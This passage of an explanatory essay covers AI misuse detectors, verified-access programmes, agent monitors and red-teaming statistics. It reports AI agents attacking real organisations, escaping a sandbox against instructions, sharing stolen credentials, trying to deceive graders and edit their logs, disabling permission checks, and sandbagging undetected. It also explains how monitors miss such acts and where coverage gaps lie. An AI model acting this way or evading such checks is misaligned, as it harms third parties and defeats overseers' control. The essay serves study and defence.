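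One solution is to let people show who they are. A detector sees only the text, but a company can also consider how likely a particular group of users is to cause harm. Let $\Lambda$ be the strength of the evidence in a request, meaning how many times more likely such a request is to come from a harmful user than from a harmless one. Using the costs from the discussion of thresholds, where $\pi$ is the base rate, $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of a missed attack, the system should intervene when

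$$\Lambda\ \geq\ \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_f}{C_m}.$$

Suppose one in 1,000 virology requests from the general public is harmful, but only one in 100,000 from vetted laboratories. The evidence then has to be about 100 times stronger to justify blocking a request from a vetted laboratory than one from the public. A false alarm also does more harm to a professional than to a curious member of the public, which raises the threshold further.

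On the other hand, a missed attack may be worse if the user has access to a more powerful model. If $C_m$ is ten times as high for verified users, the required evidence is only about ten times stronger. This is one reason to loosen the rules for a customer's field of work and leave the others alone. (All of these rates are invented.)

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September.

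The Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. By August, it was giving vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. In October, Anthropic divided the programme into three levels of access and added Mythos, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security teams apply for the level that suits their work.

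OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies are converging on selective access because it lets them sell their most capable models while controlling who uses them for hacking. The main drawback, according to the article, is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and a defender without them may be at a serious disadvantage.

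Large, well-known organisations will find it easiest to prove who they are. An independent researcher who finds bugs in her spare time may have no employer to vouch for her, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. Verification also makes an approved account more valuable to steal, and it doesn't stop someone with harmful aims who works at an approved laboratory. The company still needs detectors on approved accounts, even if they fire less often.

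Anthropic says its work on reducing wrongful blocks for Opus 5 and 5.5 also includes a less formal approach, which takes account of "trust signals" from a user's account. Some users had suspected in June that Fable's classifiers were already considering their profile and past conversations. Such signals could help people who would never apply to a programme. But users can't correct a signal they don't know about, so someone with an unusual history might get more false alarms without finding out why.

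For some tasks, a company can restrict what the model does instead of checking who is asking. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use the product without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They can use Mythos to find bugs in their own code, but they can't get it to write exploits on request.

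## Detectors for misaligned behaviour in AI agents

Vetting customers doesn't help if the model itself does something harmful that nobody asked for. This problem is most serious with agents, which are models that work on a task by themselves, sometimes for days, through tool calls such as running a command, editing a file or contacting a website. Developers usually use the term "monitor" for a detector that checks an agent's own behaviour. A monitor reads some or all of the agent's trajectory, which is the record of its instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and their results.

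### Why agents are harder to check

The harmful part of a trajectory can be short and look much like the rest. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking a fictional company's test system, as the exercise intended. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name. Within about 100 more actions, it had downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account. A monitor would have had to detect the change of target, because the task itself was to attack a system.

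A sequence of agent actions can amount to a breach even when each step looks routine. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of an agent that installs a package, looks up a credential and sends a request to an outside server.

The evidence can also be spread over several agents. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes how OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on an improvised message board. One agent posted 14 user credentials it had found, which made them available to agents in later evaluations. A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time may see one agent find a credential or another agent use it, but not both.

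Detectors have very few examples of misaligned behaviour to learn from. Anthropic's widest search covered 481 million transcripts and found four incidents across seven runs. Even if a monitor caught all seven runs, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as a third, and four of the seven were near-repeats of the same attack. Developers therefore rely heavily on prompted language models, which don't need labelled examples.

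### One monitored task

Suppose an employee asks an agent to repair a broken sales report and tells it to use only the test database. The agent first proposes installing a charting package. Before the command runs, the system sends the monitor the employee's instructions, the agent's reasoning and the proposed command. The monitor returns a score of 0.05, and the command runs.

The agent next looks for a password and finds one in a colleague's folder. Programs often need passwords, so the score rises only to 0.3. The agent then writes in its reasoning that the test data are incomplete and that the live database would have the missing figures. It proposes connecting to the live database with the colleague's password.

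A monitor that read only this last command would see an ordinary database connection. A trajectory monitor also has the employee's instruction, the origin of the password and the agent's stated reason, so it returns 0.9, which is above the threshold of 0.7. The system holds the command back. It can then explain the block to the agent and let it try something else, pause the session and ask the employee, or end the task and alert a security team. (The task and all the scores are invented.)

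Another monitor may read the complete record hours later, which developers call offline monitoring. This is too late to stop the command, but the monitor can be slower and its false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work.

### Comparing the agent's reasoning with the request

Meta's LlamaFirewall, the set of safeguards that includes CodeShield, also contains a monitor called AlignmentCheck, a language model prompted to compare an agent's reasoning with the user's request. Meta designed it mainly to detect prompt injection. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a web page and text hidden in the page causes the agent to start forwarding the user's emails, the agent's reasoning no longer matches the request.

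This comparison works best when the agent's goal has changed. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models still had the original goal of solving the exercise and went wrong only in how they pursued it. A monitor whose only information about the task was the request might have flagged nothing.

Such a monitor also needs to know the limits of the task. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents listed which systems the model could attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators to state those limits in every prompt and to give them to the monitor as well. It asks for instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). This matters for detection because a model that finds a working connection has disproved the description but has not clearly disobeyed anyone.

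### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During a test, the model improved on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to share the results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on the posting step.

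OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false. Relying on the user's review suits a company's own staff, who usually know what they asked for. It is less reliable if false alarms are common, because people who want their work finished may start approving everything.

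To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than the old ones. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but two of the misses were fairly serious, even though little came of them. In one, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine if the command had not timed out. In the other, the model logged into machines it had no good reason to use and tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees.

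The replay is also a lenient test, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. OpenAI did not publish a detection rate or a false alarm rate. It said that the first version was deliberately cautious and that the company had since reduced unnecessary interruptions. It also reported that, after several weeks of renewed use, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

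### The alarms before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on employees' coding work. It paid less attention to research workloads such as evaluations, and the Hugging Face break-in came from an evaluation. Other security tools did raise alarms, as the company's technical report shows:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
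| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, shut it down and made fixes, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

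The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so three of the four warnings came in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A more sensitive detector would have done little about the failure to act. The June alarm was correct and reached the right people, who found the message board, but they treated it as a side effect of a hacking exercise.

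Reading the agents' reasoning would have made that mistake less likely. According to OpenAI, the models were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, and sometimes tried to alter their own logs. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. A monitor is only as reliable as the logs it receives, so developers need to store them where the agent can't edit them.

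OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of misbehaviour such as deception, cheating, sabotage and data theft. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

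The pause rule may be the most useful change. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, work stops unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. Researchers will lose some time to alarms that are merely confusing, but a break-in at another company would be far worse.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI made this estimate after learning exactly what to look for, and the estimate doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a different kind of misbehaviour.

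The incident also suggests that a developer who can't monitor every run closely could start with long runs on tasks that may be impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents allowed to reason more also used the board more.

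### Testing monitors on Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through several monitors. In the first, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the second, an internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In the third, Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the similar name.

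The table shows the share of actions or turns that each monitor flagged or blocked, as reported by Anthropic:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers, reading actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% | Flagged, no rate given | About 50% |
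| Offline monitor, without the model's reasoning | About 50% | None | Not reported |

#### Classifiers built for misuse

The cybersecurity classifiers protect Fable and Opus 5 from misuse. When given the whole transcript, they flagged it within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, so Anthropic also scored the actions alone. Since a single flag ends the session, any of these classifiers would have stopped all three runs.

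They also flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. They detect hacking whether or not the target is the right one, so they would also have stopped a properly conducted exercise. Anthropic therefore doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations, which leaves a gap in the tests where a model has most reason to attack something.

#### Blocking one action at a time

In auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless the user has already allowed it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and keeps working. After three blocks in a row, the user sees a prompt to approve or reject the action.

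How soon that message appears depends heavily on the block rate. If each action had the same independent chance $p$ of a block, the expected number of actions before three consecutive blocks would be

$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3}.$$

At Mythos 5's rate of 66%, this is about seven actions. At the internal model's 7%, it is more than 3,100 actions, longer than the whole Opus 4.7 run. Real blocks come in clusters, so the true numbers would differ, but a user would probably have learned of Mythos 5's attack quickly and might never have learned of the internal model's.

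The models also reacted differently to being blocked. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The internal model rarely continued after a block, so even one block might have helped if it had come early enough. Anthropic thinks this model's block rate was low because its run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to allow.

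OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review. A second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI tried.

#### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic also runs an offline monitor over its employees' use of coding agents such as Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcripts, prompted with a description of sabotage and reckless behaviour, and a second stage filters its alarms. On the Mythos 5 run, this monitor flagged only about 1% of actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the actions as permissible. When Mythos 5's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

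Monitors should still read the model's reasoning. In the internal model's run, the tool calls and their results triggered no flags, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model identified the harm in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigating if either run raises a flag, would have caught all three incidents. It would also roughly double the cost and add false alarms, and three incidents are too few to show that it would catch the next one.

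Anthropic's investigators had made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July, they reported that the models had attacked real targets apparently because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, but they later withdrew that claim. When they edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's statements about a simulation therefore explain much less of its behaviour than they first seemed to.

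#### The real-time classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a classifier for the failure behind these incidents. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. When the classifier flags this behaviour, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This response is stricter than auto mode, which lets the agent try again, and it makes sense in an evaluation because no customer loses any work.

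Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. It gives no rates, and a monitor built in response to an incident ought to catch that incident. The classifier's narrow target is stronger evidence in its favour. It only has to detect whether the model is leaving the environment it is supposed to stay in, not whether an attack is justified.

### What searches after the fact missed

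Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some of its high-risk evaluations in real time, but once evaluations had finished, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviewed a random 5% of its transcripts (an invented figure), it would have about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and the monitor would still have to flag it.

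In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar said the company began looking properly for the break-ins on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's systems would ever have caught them. It said the earliest known incident went undetected for about three months, from April.

The true delay was longer, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant material, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a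 fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system.

The January transcript wasn't in the material that Anthropic scanned, so no monitor had judged it. As in a cascade, even a perfect detector can't catch what never reaches it. Companies that run millions of agent sessions need a reliable list of those sessions before any accuracy figures mean much.

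Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search, but it has limits. A model that did damage entirely inside Anthropic's own network might leave no public address for the first stage to find. The second stage depended on Claude's judgement, and a Claude-based monitor had already failed to flag the Mythos 5 run, although this search did find it. Even if Claude had wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to read about 9,200 to find seven.

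Investigating known incidents thoroughly is also expensive. METR (2026) estimates that it used roughly $400,000 in API credits for its independent assessment of the Hugging Face agents. OpenAI provided the credits for free but did not otherwise pay for the work.

### Why written reasoning may become less useful

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Gizmodo notes that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere were already calling this monitoring valuable but "fragile" in 2025. The evidence was reassuring for a while. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on a study in which models almost always failed to control what appeared in their chain of thought when asked to. OpenAI took this as a good sign, because a model that can't control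 its reasoning can't easily hide anything in it.

The trend reversed six months later, when the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that when testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

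These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. If it can't, it still has to write out its reasoning for difficult tasks, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better alignment. But the number of correct flags is the amount of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor catches. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as large a share of it, correct flags would also halve. OpenAI has other evaluations that favour Astra,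 so some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the flags alone.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. If developers reward a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic tries hard to avoid rewarding models this way, but discovered in 2026 that configuration errors had caused it to do so in a fraction of its training runs. Similarly, a model trained with a monitor could learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic modified its new classifier to address this risk before using it in training. Some high-risk training environments were still paused at the end of August.

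Safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) were also concerned about the design of future models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers more than once and so let a model do more work before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy this technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

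OpenAI regards alignment training as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. That order is sensible, because good training prevents misbehaviour, while a monitor can act only on what it detects. However, monitoring is also one way developers learn whether the training has worked. Anthropic had no warning from its pre-release checks of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. OpenAI accepts that it needs ways of auditing a model that don't depend on the chain of thought. Developers could examine activations instead, using probes or other tools. Anthropic found weak signs in activations that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state.

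## What adversarial testing shows, and what it cannot

Much of the evidence that detectors work comes from people who tried to beat them and mostly failed. Anthropic has published unusually detailed counts of successful attacks on four versions of its classifiers against CBRN misuse. A low count suggests that a classifier is hard to beat, but it can also result from a test that was too short or testers who weren't skilled enough.

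### Reading a small count

The table shows how many high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that worked on more than five of the eight test questions) red-teamers found in each version. The last column, calculated from these counts, gives a 95% confidence interval for each true rate, assuming every query had the same small and independent chance of success.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Plausible true rate per 1,000 queries |
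|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade starting with a small language model | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade starting with a probe (production) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four ranges overlap. The production system has the lowest observed rate, but its true rate could be anything from one vulnerability in 7.8 million queries to one in about 36,000.

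Suppose the production system were exactly as easy to break as the cascade before it. The expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries would then be

$$\lambda=\frac{5}{569{,}000}\times198{,}000\approx1.74,$$

and the chance of finding no more than one would be

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)\approx0.48.$$

Even if the new cascade were no harder to break, red-teaming would therefore produce a result this good about half the time. It would find no vulnerabilities about one time in six, so even that result would have been weak evidence of improvement. To be reasonably sure that the new cascade was harder to break, Anthropic would have needed roughly 340,000 queries with no vulnerability found, or 540,000 with only one.

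The comparison with the oldest system is also less decisive than it looks. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities would be in the production system.

Combining the three newer systems, which all examine the request and response together, gives a clearer result. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable about one time in 22. This supports the exchange design, but not any particular cascade. The evidence is only moderate, partly because the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

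### Attackers learn

These calculations wrongly assume that queries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Attackers learn something about what the classifier catches from each blocked attempt, so a participant's thousandth query is usually a better attack than the first. Queries from one person also tend to be variations on the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the production system, or about one query every half minute. The 198,000 queries must contain far fewer than 198,000 separate ideas, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the table shows.

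The tests also differed. The old pair of classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Opus 4, and the production system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of model matters much, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. That is reasonable, but a more capable model may give a fuller answer once an attack gets through, which would make the half-detail standard easier to meet. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards before testing the two cascades.

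Experience from earlier rounds could have moved the results in either direction. Returning red-teamers knew more than they had in the first round, but Anthropic had also learned from their attacks and used earlier red-teaming data to set a threshold in the first cascade.

Time is a more natural measure of effort than queries, but it also has to be interpreted carefully. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours, while the red-teamers as a group spent 1,736 hours per vulnerability found. The larger figure would be a fair estimate of the time an attacker needs if all attackers were equally skilled and discovery were mostly luck. If skill matters more, a talented attacker may need only 30 hours.

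Cunningham and colleagues also note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time for any of the four systems. This is only partly separate evidence of strength, because the minimum depends on how many discoveries were made. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery. If discoveries took 30 hours on average, with times distributed like waiting times for random events, the fastest of 13 would take only about 2.3 hours on average. For comparison, vulnerabilities in the previous cascade took 33 hours on average.

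### What other testers found

A bounty programme tests a system only against the people who join it. In 569,000 queries, participants found no jailbreak that made the first cascade answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. The outside experts who used automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the same cascade, so the bounty result was a poor guide to what the best attackers could do.

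Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, now do much of the independent testing. Cunningham and colleagues thank both, along with FAR.AI, for red-teaming versions of the Anthropic system. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits the two government bodies with materially improving its security.

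The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from Anthropic's account that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. He doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what a capable attacker could find. One of Anthropic's stated goals is to make its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. If AISI already outperforms the bounty programme, Anthropic could reach that goal and still have weaker internal testers than AISI.

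AISI's measurements show that attacks have become harder. In its December 2025 report, the time an expert needed rose at least 42 times in six months, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, though this is still only about one working day.

Each of the detectors compared earlier from Google DeepMind's cyberattack study missed some attacks that used jailbreaks, even though those jailbreaks were already known. Kramár and colleagues cite other recent research suggesting that stopping attackers who adapt is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. They propose combining their methods with measures aimed at users rather than individual requests.

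The effort needed to find a jailbreak also differs from the effort needed to use one. If someone spends 30 hours finding a jailbreak and shares it with 99 other people (an invented number), that averages 18 minutes per person. How long the jailbreak keeps working then matters as much as how long it took to find. Anthropic uses stronger classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that got past the live ones, and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. Red-teaming a fixed system doesn't measure how quickly this monitoring leads to a repair.

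### When the detector isn't running

Red-teamers usually attack a system whose detectors are switched on. They can't find a weakness in a product or a stream of traffic that nobody asked them to test. If a share $c$ of harmful traffic passes through a detector with recall $r_d$, the whole system's recall is

$$r=c\,r_d.$$

If a detector catches 99% of the harmful exchanges it checks, but 5% of all harmful exchanges come through a product where it isn't running, the system catches about 94%. A perfect detector would raise this only to 95%, because five in every six misses come through the unprotected product.

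#### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a serious failure of this kind in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, often poorly. Anthropic writes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

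The internal setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so the company had no unusual pattern of alarms to notice. In its first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, the company didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk.

The later search of the transcripts was fairly reassuring. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use.

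But the search probably flagged far less than the live classifiers would have. At the production cascade's usual refusal rate of 0.05%, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 refusals. The comparison is rough, since most of those refusals would be false alarms, one transcript can contain many exchanges, and contractors may ask different questions from customers. Even so, the gap between 66,000 and 1,197 suggests that the Sonnet 5 search targeted only the worst cases, and Anthropic's conclusion depends on how many of those it detected.

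Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and now thinks it more likely that other gaps remain undiscovered. Thezvi agrees that undiscovered gaps are the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where no classifiers were running, rather than a jailbreak.

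A few contractors had found such a route in a separate incident on the same platforms. They exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes.

#### Monitors that read a small sample

Coverage can also be partial by design. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, reports that one of the company's offline monitors for internal traffic covers 25% of the important tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic in which models use tools. According to the blog, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened on the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

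A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 100 actions against the real company it had mistaken for its target. If the monitor sampled individual actions at random, it would have had an 18% chance of reading at least one of them:

$$1-(1-0.002)^{100}\approx0.18.$$

In Anthropic's later replay, this kind of monitor flagged about half of the actions in that run. At the lower sampling rate, the chance of a flag would therefore have been about 10%, and no improvement to the monitor's accuracy could have raised it above 18%. At 25% coverage, the monitor would almost certainly have raised a flag even without better accuracy.

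Rud.is also describes an employee's agent that started other agents with their permission checks turned off, on computers holding very sensitive resources. Neither the logs nor the monitors covered them. Anthropic discovered them only after one had deleted many other jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own, but can't confirm this without a record.

Adversarial testing can find coverage gaps if its scope includes them. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring as a whole and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The public version of the Risk Report omits the remaining vulnerabilities so that attackers and future models cannot learn from them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot judge how serious those vulnerabilities are.

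#### Detectors switched off on purpose

Testers sometimes need to turn the detectors off, because they can't measure what a model is able to do if it keeps getting blocked. For this reason, the models in the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026 were running without cybersecurity safeguards. AISI had a similar problem that month. In ten of its 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with several models, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to rud.is. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These runs show how the models can behave without safeguards, but they aren't evidence that the classifiers failed.

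Anthropic also exempts some customers from its classifiers after checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps its systems secure. An outsider could still hijack an exempt customer's AI agent through prompt injection. Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. It argues that if hijacking agents worked reliably, people would already be doing it on a large scale to get free use of the models. This is a good argument against large-scale hijacking, but a weaker one against someone who needs only one suitable agent and doesn't care about making money.

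### Models outside the developer's control

Coverage gaps are largest for open-weight models. Requests to a downloaded copy never reach the developer's servers, so the developer has no requests to scan, no account to suspend and no log to search.

The same happens if someone steals the weights of a closed model. Anthropic's current security standard covers criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways of breaking in. Better detectors could make theft more attractive. According to Rud.is, Anthropic itself expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as other ways of using the models without safeguards become harder.

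A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without copying the safeguards. Red-teaming the original service does not show how the copy will behave or who will use it.

### Is raising the cost of an attack enough?

Developers and their critics largely agree that determined experts can defeat current safeguards, but they disagree about whether those safeguards are good enough when misuse could cause a catastrophe.

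One reason to make attacks harder is that most people who might want to cause mass harm aren't experts at breaking AI safeguards. Anthropic also argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated use over weeks, not a few exchanges. The attacker would therefore have to keep a jailbreak working while the company is looking for it.

Red-teaming may understate this difficulty, because the company doesn't ban participants for trying. Thirty hours of work at the average pace of the production test would produce about 170 refusals if 5% of queries were refused, which is the rate participants had to exceed for their queries to count. A real customer with 170 blocked requests about weapons would be easy to notice, although a well-funded group could attract less attention.

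Thezvi is sceptical of Anthropic's faith in its classifiers and of its focus on universal jailbreaks. He accepts that long use is more dangerous than a single conversation. But a group with one problem left to solve may need only one good answer, and a jailbreak that works on a single question would be enough to get it. The red-team counts exclude such jailbreaks because they don't meet the standard for a high-risk vulnerability.

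Whether a safeguard is strong enough depends heavily on who the attacker is. For known weapons, Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups could already succeed without AI, so its safeguards mainly have to stop people with fewer resources. Raising the time and skill needed to bypass the safeguards is a good strategy against these people. Thezvi objects that it would also matter if AI made the task much easier for a capable group.

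Anthropic accepts that AI could help even well-resourced groups with new kinds of weapon. These groups can hire experts and pay for months of attempts more easily than other attackers, so an obstacle that takes an expert a day or a week to overcome protects much less against them.

The size of the harm also affects how much protection is enough. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given group attempts to make a new biological weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of catastrophe between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is between one in 20,000 and one in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are about ten groups.

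Thezvi thinks some of these estimates are far too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. But even at Anthropic's upper figure, people could agree on how well the safeguards work and still disagree about whether they are sufficient. If safeguards prevented half of all attempts (an invented figure), they would reduce the risk from 2% to 1% per decade. That would be an enormous benefit for the cost of running a classifier, but it would leave a 1% chance per decade of an event that Anthropic expects could be at least ten times as damaging as Covid-19.

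Thezvi still considers Anthropic's current rating of biological risk, low but not negligible, reasonable for now, because very few people want to build such weapons and many practical barriers remain. Neither reason has much to do with classifiers. Anthropic has changed its strictest capability threshold for new weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may already give relevant actors significant help but don't meet the new threshold.
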